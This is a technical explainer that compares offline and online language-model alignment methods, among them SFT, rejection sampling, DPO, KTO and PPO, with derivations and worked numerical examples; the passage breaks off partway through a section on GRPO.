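# Offline and online methods for aligning language models compared: SFT, rejection sampling, DPO, KTO, DRO and PPO

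## What are these methods trying to achieve, and what do "offline" and "online" mean?

During pretraining, a large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the ones before it. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but bad at answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly answers George W. Bush, but then keeps writing about an executive order, a deadline in internet gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday.

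Post-training is the further training that makes a pretrained language model useful, and much of it aims to bring the model's answers closer to what people want. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Rejection sampling has the model write many answers to each prompt, then fine-tunes it on the best of them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from answers labelled only as desirable or undesirable, and direct reward optimisation (DRO) from answers with individual scores. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is reinforcement learning in the fuller sense. The model writes answers during training, receives a score for each, and shifts by a limited amount at every update towards the kind of answer that scored well.

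These methods need different data and very different amounts of machinery. Most of them nevertheless aim at the same mathematical target.

### Policies, rewards and three kinds of data

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. Here the action is an answer y to a prompt x, so the policy, written π(y|x), is the language model itself, treated as a probability distribution over possible answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Model Post-Training*). The model can compute this product in one pass over a finished text, whoever wrote it. Training can therefore raise or lower the probability of an answer that the model never produced, which offline methods require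 in order to work.

The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The reward, r(x, y), is a number that measures how good an answer is. It can come from a person, an automatic check, or a reward model, which is a second network trained on human judgments to score answers. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a reward model for open-ended chatbot requests, which have no single correct reply. For maths problems, they used a program that returns 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. The program has to treat equivalent forms, such as 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5, as the same answer.

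Training data come in three forms. A good answer is a prompt with a response worth copying. A preference pair is a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one. A single rated answer is a prompt, one answer and a score for that answer, such as a thumbs-up. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that preference pairs are the scarce kind. Paid raters usually produce them, and choosing the better answer gets harder as models improve and both answers are strong. Ratings of single answers, by contrast, accumulate wherever users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Their argument is about supply and doesn't address how much a model learns from each example.

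A developer with several rated answers to one prompt can also convert them into the other forms, by keeping the best as good answers or by pairing a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one as a preference pair. Lanchantin and colleagues paired the best and worst of the scored answers for chat, and a random right answer with a random wrong one for maths. Preference pairs can't be converted back into ratings, because a preference label doesn't show whether either answer was good.

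OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in three stages. According to Lambert, it first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples, mostly from human writers. It then trained a reward model on comparisons between answers to about 33,000 prompts, and finally used that reward model for reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

### The shared objective and its solution

Maximising reward and nothing else is risky when the reward is imperfect. A reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy that has trained too hard against it goes off the rails. Lambert lists the symptoms: repeated text, sudden changes of language, mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a wildly wrong answer. The usual remedy is a charge for moving away from the reference model. For a given prompt, the objective is

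J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over answers y drawn from the policy π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average over those same answers of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows large when the policy favours answers to which the reference model gave very little. The coefficient β sets the price. A large β holds the policy close to its starting point and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces this objective to work on optimal control from 2005 and 2007, which Ziegler and colleagues adopted for language models in 2019.

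The objective has an exact solution, and a few lines are enough to find it. Put both terms under one average, and write r as β · ln exp(r/β):

J(π) = −β · E[ ln( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ) ]

The product in the denominator would be a probability distribution if its values added up to one over all answers. They do not, so divide by their sum. That sum is the partition function, Z, and the division gives a proper distribution, π*:

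Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), summing over all answers y

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Putting π* back into the objective leaves

J(π) = β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J reaches its maximum, β · ln Z, when π equals π*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using calculus, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. The ideal policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and then all the probabilities rescaled to sum to one.

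The trouble is Z, which is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 answers that are ten tokens long, and nobody can score them all. Much of the difference between the methods lies in how they get round this. Rearranging the solution helps:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

The term β · ln Z depends only on the prompt. DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Direct reward optimisation trains a value function V to estimate this term for each prompt. According to Richemond and colleagues, KTO in effect treats Z as the same for every prompt in a batch. PPO does not need Z, because it improves J directly from sampled answers and their scores.

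"Shared" needs some qualification, because supervised fine-tuning and rejection sampling have no explicit KL penalty and only make chosen answers more probable. Many developers of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, have also dropped the penalty from their reinforcement learning, as Lambert reports of Magistral, Skywork OR-1 and others. They did so because their runs had grown longer and their rewards were less prone to over-optimisation.

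Dymetman points out that when β is zero and rewards are 0 or 1, every policy that always gets the answer right scores the maximum, whether it repeats one right answer or keeps the reference model's full variety of them. Any positive β favours variety in principle. In Dymetman's toy case, the reference model gives three right answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. As β shrinks towards zero, the ideal policy's probabilities tend to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keeps the same proportions and excludes the wrong answers. Dymetman also argues that real networks, which cannot represent the ideal policy exactly, tend to collapse onto a few right answers when β is very small.

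### A worked example

Suppose a model can output only three answers to a maths problem: R, which is right, and W1 and W2, which are wrong. The reward r is 1 for R and 0 for the other two. With β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is e², or about 7.389, for R and 1 for each wrong answer.

| Answer | Reward | π_ref | π_ref · exp(r/β) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 0.25 | 1.847 | 0.711 |
| W1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.173 |
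| W2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.116 |
| Sum | | 1.00 | Z = 2.597 | 1.000 |

The ideal policy gives the right answer 71.1% of the time, up from 25%. The wrong answers become less likely only because their probabilities are divided by Z, and they stay in a three-to-two ratio because they get the same reward.

The ideal policy is still wrong more than a quarter of the time because moving away from the reference model is penalized. A policy identical to the reference model has an average reward of 0.25 and no penalty, so J is 0.25. A policy that always answers R has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.5 · ln 4, or 0.693, so J is 0.307. The ideal policy has an average reward of 0.711 and a penalty of 0.234, so J is 0.477, which equals β · ln Z, as derived. The ideal policy changes with β, giving R a probability of 0.355 when β is 2 and 0.948 when β is 0.25.

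### Offline, online and the ground between them

Offline training uses a fixed set of answers collected before training starts. During online training, the model generates answers and a person, reward model or program scores them. On-policy data are answers sampled from the current version of the model. Off-policy data are answers from anywhere else, such as human writers, other models or an older version of the same model.

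Zhao and colleagues distinguish "online" training, in which fresh data keep arriving, from "on-policy" data, which come from the model being trained. A developer might sample a thousand answers from a model, score them, and then train that model on this fixed set. The training is offline, but the data are on-policy at the first update and become off-policy only as the model changes. Online training can also use off-policy data. Answers to hard problems vary enormously in length, and machines that wait for the slowest one sit idle, so some developers of reasoning models don't synchronize generation with updates. Their models train online on answers from a slightly outdated policy.

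Some methods fall between these extremes and train in rounds. They generate a large batch of answers, score them, train on the batch, and start again with the updated model. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) calls this "batched on-policy", with batches on the scale of a whole dataset and perhaps several passes over each. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses a similar scheme, on the grounds that updating a large model after every new comparison would take too much computation. Lanchantin and colleagues use a setting, s, for the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that generates answers. Training is fully online at s = 1 and offline when s is infinite. They also tried 5, 10 and 100, which they call semi-online. A larger s makes training more efficient because more answers can be generated in parallel.

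*Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, finds no agreed definition of "offline" and "online". Some researchers class reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model as offline, because such a model cannot keep representing the real source of feedback. The survey itself counts it as online, as do the definitions above. That seems the better choice for comparing methods, because generating answers during training takes time and hardware. The stricter usage is also reasonable, since a fixed reward model keeps scoring answers that look less and less like the ones it learned from, and no human checks whether the scores are still reliable.

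Some methods can be used both offline and online. DPO was designed for fixed pairs, but its loss function works on pairs from any source, and Lanchantin and colleagues ran it offline, online and at settings in between. PPO is much less flexible because it needs answers that are at most slightly outdated.

### Four criteria for comparing the methods

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, compared the six methods on four yes-or-no criteria. The first is whether a method avoids sampling answers during training, and the second is whether it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. The third is whether it can handle unbalanced data, meaning prompts for which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If every answer to a prompt is wrong, there is no right answer to copy or to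 pair with a wrong one. The fourth is whether the method can use process supervision, which is feedback on individual steps of an answer instead of one score for the whole.

| Method | Avoids sampling during training | Learns from wrong answers | Copes with unbalanced data | Can use process supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rejection sampling | Yes | No | No | No |
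| DPO | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| KTO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DRO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| PPO | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"DRO" has two meanings in this literature. Ji and colleagues use it for direct reward optimisation, but it also stands for distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case over a set of data distributions near the observed one. It is safest to keep the abbreviation for direct reward optimisation and spell out the other.

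The table comes from a paper that proposes a seventh method, direct Q-function optimisation (DQO), which gets a yes on all four criteria. Researchers proposing a new method tend to pick criteria on which it does well, so the entries may be correct but still need testing. The table also omits how well each method performs, the total resources it requires and how it affects the rest of the model's behaviour.

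Some of the entries also depend on how you read the question. Rejection sampling is marked "yes" for avoiding sampling because it samples before fine-tuning starts. It still needs many samples, and Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt as typical. The "no" for DPO on process supervision applies to the standard version, which compares whole answers, but Ji and colleagues themselves cite several groups that have applied DPO to pairs of intermediate steps.

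## How do supervised fine-tuning and rejection sampling learn from good answers?

SFT and rejection sampling minimise the same loss and have identical rows in the table by Ji and colleagues. They differ in where the answers come from. People or stronger models usually write the answers for SFT, while in rejection sampling the model generates its own answers and is trained only on the good ones.

### The SFT loss, token by token

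Take a prompt x and a good answer y* that is T tokens long. SFT minimises the negative log-probability of that answer, which *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) writes out as a sum over tokens:

L = −ln π(y*|x) = −Σ ln π(y*_t | x, y*_<t), summing over t = 1 to T

Here y*_<t is the part of the good answer that comes before token t. Each term measures how well the model predicts the next token of the good answer from everything before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the text is much smaller in volume and more carefully chosen.

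The model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. At each position, the gradient pushes the correct token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's current probability, and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's probability. Most of the update therefore comes from correct tokens to which the model gave low probability.

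Suppose the three answers in the worked example, R, W1 and W2, are single tokens with probabilities of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. Training on R pushes its logit up by 0.75 units and the other two down by 0.45 and 0.30. The wrong answers lose probability even though nobody has labelled them wrong. A second right answer missing from the data would lose probability in the same way.

### Why other people's text leaves gaps

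During SFT, the text before each token always comes from the good answer, even where the model would have written something else. In use, the model continues its own text. If it makes a mistake in the second line of a proof, it must write the third line after an error that never appeared in a training set of competent proofs. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes the result as cascading errors, in which small mistakes carry the model further from its training data as the answer gets longer.

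*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), which studies models that learn to copy a stronger model's text, derives a worst case in which the error grows with the square of the answer's length. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model has a 0.001 probability of making its first mistake at each token, and every token after that mistake is also wrong. The probability that it has made a mistake by token t is then at most 0.001 · t. Adding this up gives an average of about 5 wrong tokens over 100 tokens and about 20 over 200. Real models do better when they can detect a mistake and recover, but they get little practice at this from polished answers.

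Rejection sampling narrows the gap, because the model trains on continuing text that it wrote itself.

### Rejection sampling, step by step

The developer samples N answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. A reward model or an automatic check scores them. The developer then keeps either the best answer to each prompt or all the correct ones, and fine-tunes on those with the SFT loss. The process can be repeated with the updated model.

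Several groups developed versions of this in 2022 and 2023, which is why it has so many names. In *RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning), Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used a reward model and repeated rounds. In each round they took 2,048 prompts, sampled 8, 16 or 32 answers to each, and fine-tuned the current model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The reward levelled off after 10 to 12 rounds with 16 or 32 answers per prompt, and after 15 to 18 rounds with 8. Increasing the number of answers per prompt, N, has diminishing returns because the most that selection can add to the average reward grows with the square root of ln N. Going from 8 answers to 32 raises that maximum by only 29%, so it makes sense to update the model and sample again.

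Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used a single round and called it rejection sampling fine-tuning, or RFT. They first fine-tuned a pretrained model on the worked solutions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and sampled 100 new solutions to each problem from it. They threw out solutions with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on both the GSM8K solutions and the new ones they had kept.

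The variety of correct solutions mattered more than their number. Meta's LLaMA 7B produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions per problem, of which 5.25 were distinct, and its accuracy rose from 35.9% with SFT to 41.7% with rejection sampling. The larger 33B model got 88.7 of its 100 attempts per problem right, but only 2.78 of those solutions were distinct, and its accuracy didn't improve.

STaR, from 2022, is an earlier, related method. It generates only one answer per problem and retrains from the original model in every round, as Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. On difficult problems, STaR puts the correct answer in the prompt and has the model write the reasoning.

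Keeping only the best answer to each prompt gives every prompt equal weight, even if its best answer is bad, whereas keeping every correct answer tilts the data towards easy prompts, which the model answers correctly more often. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems, 34 of which were hard for the model. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers came from the hard problems.

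A developer can improve any model's answers without training it by drawing N answers to each request and showing the user the best one, which takes N times the compute. Fine-tuning on those best answers, sometimes called best-of-N cloning, trains the model to produce similar answers in one attempt. *BOND* (2024) describes this as minimising KL(π_BoN ‖ π), where π_BoN is the distribution of the best answers.

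### What filtering does to the worked example

If the developer keeps only correct answers and the model fits them perfectly, the model always answers R. This policy scores 0.307, compared with 0.477 for the optimal policy, because filtering by correctness has no β to limit how far the policy moves from the reference model.

Keeping the best of N answers is less strict, because one answer goes into the training set even if all N are wrong (assuming ties are broken at random). R therefore makes up 1 − 0.75^N of the kept answers.

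| Policy after a perfect fit | Probability of R | KL from reference | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Best of 4 | 0.684 | 0.415 | 0.476 |
| Ideal policy, β = 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.468 | 0.477 |
| Best of 16 | 0.990 | 1.319 | 0.330 |
| Correct answers only | 1.000 | 1.386 | 0.307 |

So N works as a rough substitute for β, and best-of-4 happens to be almost exactly optimal here. On a prompt that the model gets right 1% of the time, best-of-4 would raise that to only 3.9%. Repeating the process undoes the limit that a small N places on how far the policy moves, since two rounds of best-of-4 with a perfect fit give the same policy as one round of best-of-16.

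Developers can also add the penalty back explicitly. Dong and colleagues subtracted β · ln(π/π_ref) from each answer's reward before ranking. Raising β from 0 to 0.1 kept the model closer to its starting point and lowered its average reward from 2.143 to 2.029.

Another option is to keep every answer and weight it by exp(r/β). Out of 100 answers from the reference model, about 25 would be right, with a weight of 7.389 each, and 75 would be wrong, with a weight of 1 each. The right answers then make up 71.1% of the total weight, which is the ideal policy's probability for R. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) shows more generally that reward-weighted SFT and KL-regularised reinforcement learning can share a target distribution.

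The example has only one right answer, which makes filtering look harsher than it is. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) study the limit of the ideal policy as β goes to zero. As in Dymetman's toy case, this limit keeps only the right answers, in their original proportions. Of all the policies that are always correct, it is the closest to the original model in KL divergence. One round of rejection sampling that keeps every correct answer targets exactly this distribution. If the developer removes duplicates, as Yuan and colleagues did, the proportions change.

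### Is rejection sampling offline or online?

Ji and colleagues classify rejection sampling as needing no sampling during training. That is true of their own experiments, in which they drew 20 answers to each problem from the starting model, kept all the correct ones and trained on that fixed set. But *RAFT*, the paper they cite for the method, samples new answers from the updated model in every round.

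The table's "yes" should therefore apply only to the one-round form, which is offline. The iterated form belongs with the batched on-policy methods, and it becomes fully online if each batch is used for only one update.

The answers don't have to come from the model being trained, and answers from a stronger model can evidently work better. Dong and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small open model, on samples from the larger LLaMA 7B. GPT-Neo reached an average reward of 0.739, compared with 0.210 when it trained on its own samples.

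Sampling new answers from the updated model probably helps too, though the evidence is thin. Chaudhry took 73 counting problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model sometimes solved, and trained one version of the model on the correct answers from 192 attempts per problem, all by the starting model. For another version, Chaudhry split the 192 attempts into three rounds of 64 and drew the later rounds from the updated model. The starting model's test accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 66.9% after one round of training and 70.1% after three. The 3.2-point difference between one round and three isn't much larger than the change of up to 2.3 points that Chaudhry found when re-evaluating the same model on a different machine.

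### Filtered fine-tuning as a policy-gradient method

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, raise the average reward by following this gradient, which *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets beside the one for SFT:

∇E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) · ∇ln π(y|x)], averaging over answers y drawn from π

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong answers contribute nothing to the policy gradient. The gradient then points in the direction of the average of ∇ln π over the right answers, which is also the direction of an SFT step on those answers. The first update on a fresh batch of filtered samples is therefore a policy-gradient update, apart from its scale. Later updates on the same batch match the policy gradient less closely, because the answers came from an older version of the policy.

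Ordinary SFT fits the formula less easily, because the model didn't write the answers it trains on. *GFT* (2026) makes it fit by giving a reward of 1 only for an exact copy of the good answer and dividing that reward by π(y|x), the model's probability of producing the answer. An answer with a probability of one in a million then gets a weight of a million. The algebra is correct, but such rare rewards and extreme weights would be a poor choice for reinforcement learning.

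Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more useful connection. They show that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the average reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a short derivation, which rests on the fact that u ≥ 1 + ln u for any positive u. Setting u = π/π_ref gives

E_π[r] = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · r] ≥ E_ref[r · (1 + ln(π/π_ref))]

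where the subscripts show which model the answers come from. The only part of the right-hand side that training can change is the average of r · ln π, and raising that is the same as lowering the SFT loss on the kept answers.

The bound is exact at the start and gets looser as the policy changes. In the worked example, the bound and the true average reward both start at 0.25. Once the policy always answers R, the true average reward is 1 and the bound is 0.597. Sampling again from the updated model makes the bound exact again, which is a good reason to work in rounds. Qin and Springenberg instead tighten the bound by reweighting the examples.

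*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues in the opposite direction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is an online method that scores each answer against the average for several answers to the same prompt. The paper shows that GRPO reduces to repeated, filtered fine-tuning if the reward depends only on the final answer, every token gets equal credit, and the KL penalty and the limits on update size are ignored. But the paper's version of fine-tuning also trains on wrong answers, with negative weights, which makes it a policy-gradient method, so the equivalence is not very surprising.

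Xiong and colleagues tested the connection on maths problems, using the iterated form of RAFT. Their variant, RAFT++, corrects for stale samples by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to limit large updates. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, these changes raised average accuracy from 52.3% to 56.1%, within 0.2 points of GRPO. Weighting without clipping did worse than plain RAFT. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed as its answers became less varied, and GRPO overtook it.

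Chaudhry found a much larger gap, with GRPO 7.7 points ahead of three-round rejection sampling. The experiments differ enough that both results could be right. Xiong and colleagues used about 860,000 problems and sampled new answers at every iteration, while Chaudhry used 73 problems and refreshed the samples only three times for rejection sampling, compared with 300 times for GRPO.

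## How does PPO learn from answers it generates during training?

PPO learns from both good and bad answers, whereas rejection sampling discards the bad ones and treats all the good ones alike. PPO compares each answer's reward with the reward the model would be expected to get on that prompt. It then makes the answer more likely if its reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced the method for simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI later applied it to language models.

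### Training the reward model

Where no automatic check is available, the developer first trains a reward model on human comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, minimised this loss over preference pairs:

L = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the answer that the rater preferred and y_l is the other one. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns the difference between their rewards into a probability that a person prefers y_w. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, while a difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the probability or the loss, so Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant that gave human-written answers an average reward of zero.

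Their raters ranked four to nine answers for each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, so the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset. To prevent this, they put all the pairs from each prompt in the same update. They also trained reward models on rankings from four of five groups of raters and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

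### Four models and one round of training

PPO typically keeps four models in memory.

| Model | Changes during training? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, π | Yes | Writes the answers |
| Reference model, π_ref | No | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model, r | No | Scores each finished answer |
| Value model, V | Yes | Predicts the reward still to come from a partly written answer |

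A program can replace the reward model, and training without a KL penalty needs no reference model. The value model is often as large as the policy, but OpenAI used 6-billion-parameter reward and value models even for its 175-billion-parameter policy. OpenAI initialized the value model as a copy of the reward model.

Each round starts with a batch of prompts. The policy writes the answers, the reward model scores them, and every token is charged for departing from the reference model. Write s_t for the prompt and the tokens before token t. The reward at each token is then

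r_t = −β · ln(π(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t)), with r(x, y) added at the last token

Over the whole answer, these rewards sum to r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and the average of this sum over sampled answers is the shared objective J. Next, the value model estimates the remaining reward at each token, and PPO calculates how much better or worse the results were than those estimates. PPO then updates the policy with several small gradient steps on the batch and trains the value model on the observed rewards. The updated policy generates new answers for the next round.

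### Advantages

The advantage, A_t, estimates how much better a token was than the policy's average choice at that point. PPO usually computes it by generalised advantage estimation, a technique from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015):

δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …, up to the last token

The first line measures how much one token changed the forecast. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1, but language model developers nearly always set it to 1 because the reward is for the whole answer. The second line adds up the later changes in the forecast, with weights that shrink at a rate set by λ, a number between 0 and 1. The value after the last token is zero.

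In the worked example, each answer is a single token and only R, the right one, earns a reward. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so the penalty is zero, and the average reward is 0.25. If the value model has learned this average, a sampled R has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and a sampled wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25.

Subtracting the average makes the gradient less noisy without changing its expected value. For R's logit, the expected push from one sampled answer is 0.1875 with or without the subtraction, but the variance of that push falls from 0.105 to 0.047.

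The penalty starts to affect the reward as the policy moves away from the reference model. At the ideal policy for β = 0.5, R has a probability of 0.711, and its reward after the penalty is 1 − 0.5 · ln(0.711/0.25), or 0.477. Each wrong answer also has a reward of 0.477, because it receives a bonus for being less likely than under the reference model. Every advantage is then zero, and so is the expected update. An accurate value model would therefore end up predicting 0.477, which equals β · ln Z.

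To see what λ does, suppose a longer answer has three tokens and is correct, the penalty is negligible, and the value model predicts 0.25 before the first token, 0.60 before the second and 0.50 before the third.

| Token | δ (advantage if λ = 0) | Advantage if λ = 0.95 | Advantage if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.35 | +0.71 | +0.75 |
| Second | −0.10 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| Third | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

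With λ = 0, PPO discourages the second token because the forecast fell after it. This is useful if the value model is right but harmful if it is wrong. With λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the forecast at that token, as *EVPO* (2026) also derives. Errors in later forecasts then have no effect, but each token's advantage depends on all the random choices in the rest of the answer. A low λ therefore reduces noise but adds bias from the value model.

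The choice of λ matters more in long answers. At λ = 0.95, the actual outcome has a weight of about 10^−23 in the advantage of the first of 1,000 tokens, so that advantage depends almost entirely on the value model's forecasts. Some systems therefore move λ closer to 1 as answers get longer. A bad value model can be worse than none. *EVPO* detects this by measuring how much of the variation in rewards the forecasts explain, and treats the value model as harmful if they predict rewards less accurately than a plain average would.

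### The clipped step

Generating answers is slow, so PPO takes more than one gradient step on each batch. After the first step, the answers come from a policy that is slightly out of date. PPO maximises

J_clip = E[min(ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t)], where ρ_t = π(y_t|s_t) / π_old(y_t|s_t)

E is the average over the sampled tokens. π_old is the version of the policy that generated them, and it is much more recent than π_ref. The ratio ρ_t is the current policy's probability for a token divided by π_old's, so it starts at 1 in every round. The clip function limits this ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2.

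Suppose R's ratio has reached 1.3, so its probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.325. The unclipped term is 1.3 · 0.75 = 0.975 and the clipped term is 1.2 · 0.75 = 0.9. PPO uses the smaller term, 0.9, which stays the same if R's probability rises further, so the gradient from that sample is zero. The other cases depend on the sign of the advantage.

| Sampled answer | Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Effect of this sample |
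|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | +0.75 | 1.3 | 0.975 | 0.900 | None |
| R | +0.75 | 0.7 | 0.525 | 0.600 | Raises R |
| W1 | −0.25 | 1.3 | −0.325 | −0.300 | Lowers W1 |
| W1 | −0.25 | 0.7 | −0.175 | −0.200 | None |

Clipping stops a sample from pushing its ratio further once the ratio has moved far enough in that direction, but it allows updates that move the ratio back. A ratio can still exceed the limit, because clipping doesn't pull R's ratio back from 1.3 to 1.2, and updates from other samples can push it higher since all the tokens share one network. If every ratio stayed within the limit, R's probability would need at least six rounds to rise from 0.25 to 0.711.

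Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on updates, though the negative average was due to a very poor result on one task. When they replaced clipping with a KL penalty for moving away from π_old, the best average was 0.74.

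### InstructGPT

InstructGPT made this pipeline standard. In its PPO stage, the policy generated 256,000 answers in 500 rounds of 512. OpenAI split each round into eight groups of 64 and took one gradient step on each group, for 4,000 steps in total. It set β to 0.02 and ε to 0.2, and mixed in some pretraining text to protect the model's other abilities.

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, the pretrained model it came from, 85% of the time, but that result includes the gains from SFT. Against a model of the same size with SFT alone, InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time, which better measures what the reward model and PPO added.

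### Does a language model need all this?

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that PPO protects against large, noisy updates, which are mostly not a problem for language models. One such update can wreck the training of a simulated robot, which starts with a random policy. A language model starts from pretraining and SFT, with nearly all its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates should be much more stable.

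Their experiments supported this. PPO's reward rose steadily as they increased λ from 0 to 1, which suggests that the value model's bias hurt training more than its noise reduction helped. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it either made no difference or helped slightly. They also question whether each token should count as a separate action, since training can treat the whole answer as one action if only the finished answer gets a meaningful reward.

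REINFORCE, a method from 1992, multiplies ∇ln π(y|x) by the answer's reward minus a baseline. The baseline can be as simple as the average of all rewards so far. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other answers as each answer's baseline. Neither method needs a value model.

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful and harmless dialogue, using the open models Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each model's answer was better than a reference answer. "Vanilla policy gradient" in the table is PPO with λ = 1 and without the ratio or clipping.

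| Method | Win rate, summaries (Pythia) | Win rate, dialogue (Pythia) | Win rate, dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

Vanilla policy gradient, which still uses a value model and works token by token, already achieved most of REINFORCE's lead over PPO. Treating the whole answer as one action added at most 3 points, so its main benefit is simplicity. RLOO improved results further but required sampling more answers.

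The 20-point jump on Llama may come from a badly tuned PPO run, since PPO's dialogue answers there averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO. The other two comparisons are stronger evidence against PPO's machinery because their gaps are smaller and more believable.

### GRPO

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, introduced group relative policy optimisation in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It had two complaints about the value model: it takes a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last one gets a score. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt instead and computes

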